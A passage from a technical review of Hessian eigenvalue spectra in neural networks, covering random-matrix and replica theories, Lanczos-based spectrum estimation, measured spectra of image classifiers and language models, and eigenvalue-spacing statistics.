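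The theory also covers deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and sample count grow together. It predicts the largest eigenvalue of their neural tangent kernel, which rises during training until the step size limits it (the edge of stability). This rise is nearly independent of width under $\mu$P but depends strongly on width under the scaling of the lazy limit. The difference helps explain why a learning rate tuned on a small model can carry over to a larger one under $\mu$P but not under the lazy scaling.

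On larger tasks, the spectrum was no longer a fixed bulk with a few outliers. In a residual network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the bulk itself moved to the left and grew a tail on the right. The bulk changed more in six-layer GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens of text. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to the number of outputs. Each output adds its own direction to an update, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens far exceeds a width of 768, so the update can reach every direction in the weight matrix. They model this case with a linear network whose number of outputs grows with its width. The model reproduces a changing bulk, but they could analyse only a single step.

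### Eigenvalues that a density leaves out

Another approach describes only the minimum at the end of training. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) studies a student network with $N$ inputs, $K$ hidden units and fixed output weights, in which each hidden unit receives a separate group of $N/K$ inputs. A teacher network with the same structure labels Gaussian inputs, and the student minimizes the squared loss plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights.

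The replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that is not fully rigorous, gives the typical properties of the minima, such as the length of the student's weights and their overlap with the teacher's. A second replica calculation shows that the Stieltjes transform of the Hessian solves a cubic equation whose coefficients depend on these few numbers. The model of Pennington and Bahri also led to a cubic, but that equation came from assumptions about random matrices, while this one is derived from the properties of the minimum.

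Annesi and colleagues compared the predicted density with the density measured in networks of 2,000 inputs and 20 hidden units that they had trained by gradient descent. The match was excellent when the student had to reproduce the teacher's real-valued output. When it had to reproduce only the sign of that output, the match was just as good if the training set was small or large. For training sets of intermediate size and weak regularization, the minima form many separate clusters, and the measured density differed slightly from the theory. In this regime, the lower edge of the spectrum without the regularization penalty lies exactly at $-\lambda$, so the flattest directions of the bulk have zero curvature when the penalty is included.

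With large training sets, however, the sign-learning networks had 20 eigenvalues below the bulk, one for each hidden unit, that the theory did not predict. Their eigenvectors align closely with the teacher's weights. These eigenvalues make up a fraction $K/N$ of the spectrum, which is 1% in the simulated networks but zero in the theoretical limit, because the calculation takes $N$ to infinity with $K$ fixed and only then lets $K$ grow.

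Annesi and colleagues exclude the 20 eigenvalues when they compare the edge of the bulk with the theory. Finding those eigenvalues would take a separate calculation like the determinant conditions above.

### What the theories still assume

The theories make different compromises to stay solvable:

| Theory | Network | What goes to infinity | Data | Part of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Any depth | Width | Any fixed set | All of it, if lazy |
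| Fan and Wang | Any depth | Width, samples, inputs | Nearly orthogonal | Initialization |
| Wang and colleagues | One hidden layer, output weights fixed | Width, samples, inputs | Gaussian | All of it, bulk only |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | Softmax classifier in the worked-out case | Samples, inputs | Gaussian clusters, fresh for the Hessian | One pass through the data |
| Montanari and Wang | One hidden layer, output weights fixed | Samples, inputs; width only afterwards | Gaussian | A fixed number of steps |
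| Park and colleagues | One linear layer | Inputs, outputs | Unlimited Gaussian | All of it |
| Lauditi and colleagues, nonlinear | Any depth | Width | Any fixed set | A fixed number of steps |
| Lauditi and colleagues, linear | Any depth, linear units | Width, samples, inputs | Gaussian | A fixed number of steps |
| Annesi and colleagues | One hidden layer, separate inputs per unit | Samples, inputs; width only afterwards | Gaussian | The minimum at the end |

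None of these theories follows the spectrum of a nonlinear network with several trained layers when the number of samples grows with the width. The theories of outliers also assume that the number of directions to learn stays fixed, or at least becomes a vanishing share of the total, as the network grows. That assumption fails most clearly in language models.

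## Measured spectra of trained networks

To check these theories against a trained network, we need the network's spectrum, but the matrix is too big to store unless the network is tiny. The Hessian of a network with 15 million parameters has 225 trillion entries, which would take up 900 terabytes at 32 bits each. Researchers therefore estimate the spectra of larger networks without constructing the full matrix.

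### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

These methods require only the product of the Hessian with a vector $v$. With $v$ held fixed, the gradient of the single number $\nabla L\cdot v$ is $Hv$, so a second backward pass computes the product in about the time it takes to compute a few gradients. Pearlmutter described this method in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (1994).

Now draw $v$ at random, with length 1. If $H$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$, then for any function $f$

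$$v^\top f(H)\,v=\sum_{i=1}^P(v\cdot u_i)^2f(\lambda_i)$$

Each weight $(v\cdot u_i)^2$ averages $1/P$, so the weighted sum of $f$ is on average the mean of $f$ over the spectrum. With millions of eigenvalues, the random errors in the weights mostly cancel, so a few probe vectors are enough. The errors don't cancel for a single eigenvalue, whose weight can be far from $1/P$.

The Lanczos algorithm turns repeated products into an estimate of the spectrum. It starts from $v$. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by $H$, removes the components along all earlier vectors, and rescales the rest to length 1. In the basis of these $m$ vectors, $H$ becomes a small $m\times m$ matrix, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and right next to it. The eigenvalues $\theta_j$ of the small matrix are the Ritz values. The squared first entry of each of its eigenvectors gives a weight $\omega_j$,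 and

$$v^\top f(H)\,v\approx\sum_{j=1}^m\omega_jf(\theta_j)$$

This is exact if $f$ is a polynomial of degree at most $2m-1$. So $m$ steps determine the first $2m-1$ moments of the probe-weighted spectrum, but nothing else about it. For example, two steps on a large matrix with a semicircle spectrum return the values $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ with weight $\frac12$ each, the same result as for a matrix whose only eigenvalues are $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$. Ten steps on the semicircle return ten values, the outermost at 96% of the true edge. The ends of a spectrum can therefore be estimated in far fewer steps than its shape.

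Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, scaled this method up to networks with tens of millions of parameters. They used 90 steps with ten probe vectors and smoothed the result with a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.003. On a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough that they could compute every eigenvalue, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one probe took about half as long as training the network.

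*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest. That limit is 1/100 of the largest eigenvalue for ten steps, 1/8,100 for 90 steps and about 1/1,400,000 for 1,200 steps. The Ritz values near zero lump smaller eigenvalues together.

Rounding errors also make the Lanczos vectors, which are perpendicular in exact arithmetic, gradually lose that property, and the algorithm then finds the same large eigenvalue again. Preventing these copies, called ghosts, requires storing every vector and subtracting from each new one its components along the earlier ones. Granziol (2025) left out this correction when running *HessFormer*, a software package for Hessians of large language models, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and saw several ghosts within 25 steps. Meterez and colleagues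 stored all 1,200 vectors for a model with 168 million parameters, which took about 750 gigabytes. For a model with 120 billion parameters, even ten vectors take 4.8 terabytes at 32 bits.

The largest models often can't run a second backward pass either, because the software that spreads them over many processors doesn't support it. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, replace it with a difference of two gradients:

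$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

If the finite-difference step $\varepsilon$ is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, the difference is mostly rounding error. In tests on Pythia-160M, a public language model with 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$ the outliers disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a badly chosen $\varepsilon$ can produce false evidence for random matrix theory.

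### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

The first measurements used networks small enough to compute the whole Hessian. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 handwritten digits. After training, a handful of eigenvalues were large and nearly all the rest were close to zero. Adding hidden units only added more eigenvalues near zero.

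They then used a toy problem, two clusters of points in the plane, with networks of 18 to 434 parameters. Exactly two eigenvalues lay outside the bulk at every size, and the same was true under squared loss. When they spread the clusters until they overlapped, the two outliers grew by much more than they usually varied between random starts. These results suggested that the data determine the outliers and the network size determines the bulk.

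Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units to sort points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters. The number of Hessian eigenvalues above a visible gap matched the number of clusters. The match is looser in their full set of runs, because the count depends on where the cutoff is placed. For ReLU networks trained by full gradient descent, a cutoff at the bend in the ranked eigenvalues gave counts of 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49, while a cutoff at the largest gap gave 3, 6, 11, 4 and 50. For tanh networks trained the same way on up to 20 clusters, the largest gap gave 2 or 3 every time.

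In the same study, varying the number of hidden units from 10 to 70 while training on the same 1,000 digits hardly changed the largest eigenvalues. Training a small convolutional network with 512 images per step instead of 10 produced the same number of outliers, but they were larger. Some negative eigenvalues remained long after training had stopped making progress. They were orders of magnitude smaller than the positive outliers, and their share of the spectrum did not change as the network grew.

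Sagun and colleagues attribute the flat bulk to the limited rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix. With 1,000 images and ten outputs, the rank is at most 10,000, so for a network with 70 hidden units and 55,660 parameters the matrix has at least 45,660 zero eigenvalues. The Hessian of the network with 10 hidden units was also extremely singular, even though its 7,960 parameters are fewer than the rank bound, so the bound is only part of the explanation. Symmetries that leave the network's function unchanged account for some of the other flat directions.

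### ImageNet-scale networks and batch normalization

Ghorbani and colleagues measured the spectrum repeatedly during training, for residual networks and for VGG networks, which have no residual connections. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but vanished within the first 1% of training steps, after which the overall shape settled. A calculation that assumes random weights therefore stops describing at least the negative end of the spectrum soon after training begins.

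In networks without batch normalization, large isolated eigenvalues appeared quickly, and the gradient became concentrated in their eigenvectors. Both effects were almost absent with batch normalization. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the outliers slow training because the gradients of individual batches point mostly along the outliers' eigenvectors, while much of the remaining progress lies along directions with tiny eigenvalues.

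In one test, changing only how a network computed its batch normalization statistics brought back the outlier eigenvalues and made training much slower. The fast and slow networks had almost the same largest Hessian eigenvalue, or sharpness, so sharpness alone does not determine training speed.

### Why the outliers follow the classes

The Gauss-Newton matrix averages products of gradients without subtracting the mean gradient. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure* (Papyan, 2019) bases its explanation of outlier eigenvalues on this fact. When a group of gradients shares a common mean, that mean adds a rank-one term to the matrix, which can produce an outlier.

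Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent Properties of the Local Geometry of Neural Loss Landscapes*, turned the idea into a simple model. Let $g_{n,k}$ be the gradient of output $k$ for sample $n$, and suppose that it consists of a mean that depends only on the output, plus independent noise:

$$g_{n,k}=c_k+\text{noise}$$

Without the noise, the Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy is

$$G=\sum_{k,l=1}^K\bar Q_{kl}\,c_kc_l^\top$$

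where $\bar Q$ is the softmax matrix $Q_n$ averaged over the samples. Since an equal shift of all $K$ outputs has no effect under softmax, $G$ has at most $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues.

Suppose the $c_k$ are perpendicular with length $s$ and every class has probability $1/K$. The $K-1$ outliers then equal $s^2/K$. Suppose also that each gradient contains noise as long as its mean. With far more parameters than data, the noise vectors of different samples are nearly perpendicular, so each adds its own eigenvalue of about $s^2/(NK)$. The outliers are $N$ times as large as the bulk eigenvalues, or 50,000 times with 50,000 images, even though half of each gradient's squared length is noise.

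The model also explains why the gradient concentrates in the outlier directions. The loss gradient of one sample is the sum of its output gradients weighted by the errors $q_k-y_k$, so without the noise it would lie entirely in the span of the $c_k$. But such outliers don't prove that a network has learned, because the large eigenvalues that Karakida and colleagues calculated for random weights also come from mean gradients.

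In a trained classifier, the mean gradient also depends on the sample's true class, which gives $K^2$ means instead of $K$. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan attributes several features of measured spectra to these means, including the outliers and the smaller bumps beyond the edge of the main bulk. His earlier *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) found that the main bulk has a heavier tail than the Marchenko-Pastur law. The noise in the simple model would produce a Marchenko-Pastur bulk, so the model explains the outliers but not the rest of the spectrum.

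The outlier eigenvectors have a simple form within each layer. If the activations and backpropagated signals are roughly independent, the layer's block of the Hessian is approximately a Kronecker product, whose eigenvectors are products of an activation pattern and a signal pattern. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Dissecting Hessian* that the top eigenvectors form low-rank matrices when reshaped to match the weight matrix, and that the top eigenspaces of different models overlap strongly.

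### A direct test of the semicircle and Marchenko-Pastur laws

The spin-glass model predicts a semicircle for the whole Hessian, while Pennington and Bahri's model predicts a Marchenko-Pastur law for the Gauss-Newton matrix and a semicircle for the residual matrix. Granziol (2020) checked these predictions on image classifiers trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. He used Lanczos estimates for VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network with 15.3 million parameters, and PreResNet-110, a 110-layer residual network.

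Unlike a semicircle, both Hessian spectra had a sharp peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk, and outliers, some of them negative. The VGG-16 network here used batch normalization and still had outliers, so batch normalization does not always remove them.

For the Gauss-Newton matrix of VGG-16, there are about three parameters for each combination of image and class, so the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts that 67% of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. It predicts that the rest lie well away from zero, between 0.56 and 7.6 times the mean eigenvalue. The measured spectrum had no such gap. Most of the remaining eigenvalues were close to zero, and the density fell rapidly with distance from zero. Choosing a smaller variance for the random matrix's entries would close the predicted gap, but only by pushing all the eigenvalues to zero.

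This rules out the Marchenko-Pastur law for the network, but it does not show which assumption fails. The softmax matrix $Q_n$ gives each sample a different weight, which falls from 0.5 when the prediction is split evenly between two classes to about 0.0002 at a confidence of 0.9999. Even if the Jacobian's entries were independent, the spectrum would therefore spread over several powers of ten, with many eigenvalues near zero. The test does not cover squared loss, which Pennington and Bahri's model uses and which weights all samples equally.

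The residual matrix did not follow a semicircle either. Its spectrum had a sharp peak at zero, a fast decay and some outliers, though these were smaller than the Gauss-Newton matrix's. Papyan had found that the residual matrix does not contribute to the Hessian's outliers. Finite size probably doesn't explain any of these mismatches, because the known error bounds shrink like $P^{-1/4}$, which is less than 2% for VGG-16.

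As expected under cross-entropy, the residual matrix also remained nonzero after perfect classification. When VGG-16 classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, at a loss of about 0.001, the estimated smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian was still −0.004. The true value could be lower but not higher, because the estimate is a Ritz value, and Ritz values lie between the smallest and largest true eigenvalues.

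### Outliers and the layered loss surface

Granziol also argues that outliers undermine the spin-glass picture, in which minima dominate at low loss and saddle points of increasing index appear in layers above them. The count of critical points relies on the extreme eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix staying near the edge of the semicircle, since the probability that they stray falls off like $e^{-CP^2}$. The bounds he cites for other random matrices are much weaker. This removes the proof but doesn't show that the result is false, so the outliers are the stronger part of his argument.

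Take a semicircle of radius $2\sigma$ and add a single direction with extra curvature $-\beta$. If $\beta>\sigma$, an outlier appears at a distance

$$\beta+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

below the centre. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and the loss is low enough to put the centre at 2.2. The whole semicircle then lies above zero, between 0.2 and 4.2, and the critical point is a minimum. With one extra direction of curvature −2, an outlier appears at $2.2-2.5=-0.3$ and the same point becomes a saddle. The loss therefore no longer determines the index. Positive outliers would not matter here, but the trained networks had negative ones as well.

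The derivation of the layers therefore fails for matrices with such outliers. The critical points of real networks may still be layered, but testing this would require searching for critical points at many loss values.

### Product and sparse random matrices

As alternatives, Granziol proposes two families of random matrix that have a peak at zero. The first is a product of several Gaussian matrices, which also appears in the Jacobian of a deep linear network. Multiply $L$ square Gaussian matrices and form the product times its transpose. The equation $z=(1+u)^{L+1}/u$ from the Jacobian calculation then gives a density that grows like

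$$\rho(\lambda)\sim\lambda^{-L/(L+1)}$$

near zero. For a single matrix this is $\lambda^{-1/2}$, and for many matrices it approaches $1/\lambda$. If one of the matrices is much narrower than the others, it limits the rank of the product, and a share of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. Simulated products of five matrices looked much like the measured Gauss-Newton spectrum.

For the residual matrix of VGG-16, he reports excellent agreement with a density proportional to $|\lambda|^{-2+2/L}$. That formula describes the complex eigenvalues of a non-symmetric matrix product, but the residual matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. The curves have similar shapes, but the match does not follow from the structure of the network.

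The second family consists of sparse matrices, whose rows have only a few nonzero entries on average. Their spectra have a sharp peak at zero and a tail beyond the semicircle's edge. To see whether real Hessians are sparse, he sampled rows from those of VGG-16. About 84% of the entries were smaller than $10^{-6}$, but only about 8% were smaller than $10^{-8}$, the hardware's precision limit. Because most entries are small but few are zero, he concludes that sparsity affects the spectrum but cannot determine it alone.

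A later measurement that did not use the Lanczos algorithm also fits the product picture. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-layer residual network with 270,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 1,500 images and computed its nonzero eigenvalues from a smaller matrix with one row for each pair of image and class. The number of large eigenvalues equalled the number of classes. Below them, the density approached $1/\lambda$, which means that each tenfold range of $\lambda$ contains the same number of eigenvalues.

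This shape was absent at the start and emerged during training. With randomly shuffled labels, the network still fit the training data perfectly, but training moved eigenvalues from the smallest values to moderate and large ones. The spectrum therefore depends on what the network learns, and a random ensemble matched to the architecture would not capture the difference.

### Language models

Work on language models has split into a few measurements of very large models at shallow depth and one much deeper measurement of a small model:

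| Study | Largest network | Parameters | Lanczos steps | Stored all vectors | Resolves down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Inception V3 (images) | Over 10 million | 90 | Yes | 1/8,100 of the largest |
| Granziol, *HessFormer* | DeepSeek-distilled Llama | 70 billion | 10 | No | 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | OpenAI's open-weight model | 120 billion | 10 | No | 1/100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | Their own transformer | 168 million | 1,200 | Yes | 1/1,400,000 |

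The last column applies the rule of thumb.

*HessFormer* found outliers on both sides of zero in the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the negative ones were larger in magnitude. With a quarter of a small Wikipedia dataset, the Ritz values ran from −82,222 to 21,408. This is strange for a trained model, because a large negative eigenvalue means the loss curves steeply downward in some direction. On news text, the spectrum of a 1.5-billion-parameter model decayed roughly like a power law, with more outliers as the amount of data grew. On random input, the outliers disappeared.

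The choice of data may account for some of the negative eigenvalues. *HessFormer* found that those of Pythia-12B disappeared on the model's training data, which are public, once the sample was large enough. On Wikipedia text they remained, although all the eigenvalues shrank in magnitude as the sample grew. Small samples exaggerate negative curvature, because the smallest eigenvalue of a Hessian averaged over a few samples is, in expectation, below that of the full average. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the Hessian spectra of Pythia models decay quickly but sometimes have negative eigenvalues.

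The 120-billion-parameter measurement again showed very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev suggest this is because the model had not memorized the test text, which would leave directions of steep descent. They used sequences of only 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), could not vary the amount of data, and call the plot "only indicative". They don't fit a power law, and ten steps would be too few to support one.

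Meterez and colleagues trained a transformer with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens on 3 billion tokens of web text, using Adam with 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences per step. They computed each Hessian product over 10 million tokens, and using 100 million made no significant difference. The same method accurately recovered known artificial spectra.

At the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum broke into two parts near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors above the break lay mostly in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into one score per token. This extends the rule of one outlier per class to a case with thousands of outliers, though they are still only 0.005% of the spectrum.

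Below the break, the eigenvalues followed a power law in their rank $i$:

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx0.96\ \text{(Gauss-Newton)},\quad\alpha\approx0.65\ \text{(Hessian)}$$

This tail had the same shape for all three batch sizes and after preconditioning, which rescales the matrix the way Adam rescales its steps. The tail's eigenvectors were spread across layer types in proportion to the number of parameters in each type. The spectra changed little between the halfway point and the end of training.

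This power law differs from the one in the image classifier. A decay of $i^{-\alpha}$ corresponds to an eigenvalue density of $\lambda^{-1-1/\alpha}$, or about $\lambda^{-2}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix. Each tenfold range of $\lambda$ then contains about eleven times as many eigenvalues as the range above it, whereas a $1/\lambda$ density puts equally many in each. The eigenvalue density of a product of random matrices is never steeper than $1/\lambda$ near zero, so such a product could describe the image classifier but not the tail of the language model.

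Meterez and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues, both with and without preconditioning. With preconditioning, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first layer of each feed-forward block. They think a likely cause is units that almost never activate. Adam divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes, which is nearly zero for such units, and this inflates the preconditioned curvature. If so, these outliers come from the optimizer's rescaling at least as much as from the loss surface.

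Negative curvature seems to matter little late in training. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic built only from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and continued training. When they switched 90% of the way through, the quadratic predicted the decrease in loss to within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the training budget at every batch size. When they switched halfway through, it failed almost immediately at the two smaller batch sizes.

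### Exactly zero, or merely small

Exact Hessians of small networks, Lanczos estimates and the sample-based Fisher matrix show that nearly all eigenvalues of a trained network are tiny compared with the largest. They also show that a classifier usually has about as many outlier eigenvalues as classes, and that the bulk follows neither the semicircle law nor the Marchenko–Pastur law. Because the methods agree, these findings don't depend on the weaknesses of any one of them.

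The tiny eigenvalues can't be distinguished from zero in these measurements. For the 70-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text, *HessFormer* reports one Ritz value of 0.0145 that carries practically all the weight. The other nine have a combined weight of $7\times10^{-10}$, which corresponds to about 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues. On news text the dominant Ritz value is about $10^{-6}$. Granziol notes that this is about ten times the relative precision of 32-bit numbers and leaves open whether it counts as zero. But the worst-case rounding error of one Lanczos step grows with the largest eigenvalue, and for eigenvalues near 80,000 it is about 0.015, enough to account for both values.

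Even the large Ritz values may be spurious. A single genuine eigenvalue of this model should have a weight of about $1.4\times10^{-11}$. On news text, the Ritz value of −71,472 has a weight about ten thousand times smaller and is within 1% of the most negative value, so it is probably a ghost.

The deepest measurement, by Meterez and colleagues, used 1,200 steps and followed the spectrum over about six powers of ten. They measured the power law only over that range, and smaller eigenvalues remain unresolved. The Hessian's exponent of 0.65 is less certain than the Gauss-Newton exponent, because the algorithm has to resolve both the positive and the negative end of the Hessian's spectrum before it reaches the middle. For the largest models, ten steps determine only 19 moments of a spectrum with billions of eigenvalues, and many quite different spectra share those moments.

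## Spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues

Random matrix theory makes separate predictions for the overall shape of a large matrix's spectrum and for the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. Granziol found that the predicted shape does not match trained networks, but the prediction for the gaps often holds even when the predicted shape is wrong. The classic example is the energy levels of the nuclei Wigner studied, whose gaps fit the prediction although their overall distribution is not a semicircle.

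### Why random eigenvalues keep their distance

The standard model is the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble (GOE), which consists of symmetric matrices with independent Gaussian entries whose variance is twice as large on the diagonal as off it. A $2\times2$ example shows how the gaps behave. If the diagonal entries are $a$ and $c$ and the off-diagonal entry is $b$, the two eigenvalues differ by

$$\sqrt{(a-c)^2+(2b)^2}$$

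Under the GOE, $a-c$ and $2b$ are independent Gaussians with the same variance, so the gap is the length of a random vector in the plane. It vanishes only if both components vanish, which makes very small gaps rare. Rescaling the gap $s$ to have mean 1 gives the Wigner surmise:

$$p(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}$$

The Wigner surmise is exact for $2\times2$ GOE matrices and very accurate for GOE matrices of any size. If the eigenvalues are uncorrelated, like those of a diagonal matrix with independent random entries, the gaps follow $p(s)=e^{-s}$ instead, and the smallest gaps are the most likely. About 9.5% of uncorrelated gaps are shorter than a tenth of the mean, compared with 0.8% under the Wigner surmise.

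Gaps are naturally shorter where eigenvalues are dense, so the comparison needs a correction called unfolding. It replaces each eigenvalue with the average number of eigenvalues below it, which makes the mean gap 1 everywhere. But this requires a good estimate of the density. The ratio of consecutive gaps avoids the problem, because the local density cancels:

$$r_i=\frac{\lambda_i-\lambda_{i-1}}{\lambda_{i-1}-\lambda_{i-2}},\qquad p_{\rm GOE}(r)=\frac{27}{8}\,\frac{r+r^2}{(1+r+r^2)^{5/2}},\qquad p_{\rm uncorrelated}(r)=\frac{1}{(1+r)^2}$$

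The GOE formula comes from $3\times3$ matrices, and *Average weighted ratio of consecutive level spacings for infinite-dimensional orthogonal random matrices* (2025) describes it as qualitatively accurate for large ones. The average ratio of the smaller to the larger of two neighbouring gaps can also distinguish the two cases, as it is 0.536 under the GOE and 0.386 for uncorrelated eigenvalues.

### The test on small networks

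Baskerville, Granziol and Keating, in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, made this comparison for neural networks. The Lanczos method estimates a density but does not resolve individual gaps, so they used networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian:

| Network | Data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | MNIST | 7,850 |
| Hidden layers of 10 and 100 units | MNIST | 9,960 |
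| Hidden layers of 10, 100 and 100 units | MNIST | 20,060 |
| Linear classifier on the features of a pretrained ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 5,130 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 19,217 |
| Hidden layers of 100, 100 and 50 units | Bike rentals, 13 input variables | 16,601 |

The paper gives 9,860 for the second network, but the layer widths give 9,960. The last three counts also come from the layer widths. The first five networks used cross-entropy loss and the last used squared loss. The convolutional network clearly learned, though its 69% accuracy was far below the best results on CIFAR-10.

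They computed Hessians over whole datasets and over batches of 64 samples, on training and test data, before and after training. To unfold the batch spectra, they estimated the average density from two thirds of the batches and measured the gaps in the remaining third. For the whole datasets, they used only ratios of consecutive gaps, because each dataset gives a single spectrum.

The Hessians had many zero eigenvalues, and the Wigner surmise fitted poorly when these were included, so Baskerville, Granziol and Keating dropped every eigenvalue smaller than $10^{-20}$ in magnitude. For the largest MNIST network, this removed between 29% and 40% of the eigenvalues in each batch.

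After that the histograms followed the GOE curves closely. The agreement was the same for training and test data, for batches and whole datasets, and for trained and untrained networks. It also held for the Gauss-Newton matrix of the bike-rental network. None of the measured densities was a semicircle. The paper calls the agreement "striking" but shows only histograms, with no test statistic or average ratio to compare with 0.536.

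The handling of zero eigenvalues weakens the batch results. A linear classifier with ten classes has a Hessian of rank at most $64\times9=576$ on a batch of 64 images. With the ResNet-34 features, at least 4,554 of the 5,130 eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero. Rounding errors turn these zeros into small nonzero numbers, typically around $10^{-16}$ times the largest eigenvalue in 64-bit arithmetic and $10^{-7}$ in 32-bit. A cut-off of $10^{-20}$ fails to remove most of them. The same paper also reports GOE spacings for this Hessian without any cut-off. Most of those spacings must be between eigenvalues that are zero in exact arithmetic, so the agreement probably comes from the rounding errors, which can themselves act like a random symmetric matrix. The Gauss-Newton result has the same problem, because one output and 64 samples give at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues out of 16,601.

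The ratios over whole datasets are better evidence. With 10,000 test images, the rank limit no longer matters for the ResNet-34 features, and the only eigenvalues forced to be zero are the one in ten that result from the symmetry of the softmax function. Keating (2024), in *Machine Learning and Random Matrices*, also varied the cut-off for an untrained linear classifier on MNIST, up to $10^{-4}$, well above rounding error, and describes the match to the Wigner surmise as close. At the highest cut-off, the longest gaps were still about six times the mean. The surmise gives such a gap a probability of less than one in a trillion, so the match does not extend to the far tail, perhaps because the density is hard to estimate where eigenvalues are sparse.

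### How little randomness it takes

Matrices with very different spectra can have the same spacings because a tiny amount of noise is enough to produce them. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise to a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix little by little, and let $t$ measure how much we have added. The eigenvalues then move according to an equation known as Dyson Brownian motion:

$$d\lambda_k=\frac{dB_k}{\sqrt N}+\frac1N\sum_{l\ne k}\frac{dt}{\lambda_k-\lambda_l}$$

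The first term is a random jitter. The second pushes each eigenvalue away from the others, most strongly from its closest neighbours. If $N$ eigenvalues fill an interval of length 1, neighbours are about $1/N$ apart, so the nearest one pushes at a speed of about 1 and the gap has changed substantially by time $t\approx1/N$. The spectrum of the noise then has a radius of about $2/\sqrt N$, or 0.014 for $N=20{,}060$, so the gaps follow GOE statistics while the overall density has hardly changed.

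The same spacings therefore appear in matrices unrelated to training. In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) computed covariance matrices of the pixels in standard image datasets. Most of these eigenvalues follow a power law and those of pure Gaussian noise follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, but both sets have GOE spacings. *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023) reports GOE spacings in matrices built from simulations of chaotic and turbulent flows.

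Baskerville, Granziol and Keating give an example of a random loss function whose Hessian can have many eigenvalue densities, with or without outliers and zero eigenvalues, but always has the same spacing ratios. The covariances they give imply that this Hessian is a GOE matrix plus one random number added to every diagonal entry. That number shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount, so the gaps don't change.

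Not every Hessian has GOE spacings. If the linear classifier on ResNet-34 features used squared loss, its Hessian would consist of ten identical blocks, one per class. Every eigenvalue would occur ten times, so nine gaps in ten would be zero. GOE spacings therefore show that the eigenvalues are strongly coupled and that the matrix does not split into many independent parts.

Eigenvalue spacings are much less informative about training. Unfolding removes the eigenvalues' scale, so two Hessians with sharpness 1 and 1,000 can have identical spacing statistics. The cut-off removes the peak at zero, and ten outliers contribute only about ten gaps out of thousands. A test that gives the same result before and after training can't detect what the network has learned.

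Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found the same insensitivity in the singular values of weight matrices. They trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 in a lazy, an intermediate and a strongly feature-learning regime. Test accuracy was 50.4%, 55.2% and 52.7%, but the spacings matched the Wigner surmise in all three. The regimes differed in their large singular values and the corresponding singular vectors. Thamm and colleagues also warn that random-looking weights can contain information, since a student network that learns to copy a random teacher perfectly still has weights that look random.

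Baskerville, Granziol and Keating suggest, by analogy with physics, that the training of neural networks cannot be reduced to a smaller set of equations, because their Hessians have GOE spacings. Quantum systems have GOE spacings if their classical versions are chaotic, and uncorrelated levels if their classical versions are exactly solvable. The softmax classifier that Ben Arous and colleagues analysed is a counterexample. Its Hessian starts out as a multiple of a sample covariance matrix, which has GOE spacings, yet a small set of differential equations describes the classifier's training.

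### Predicting outliers from generic assumptions

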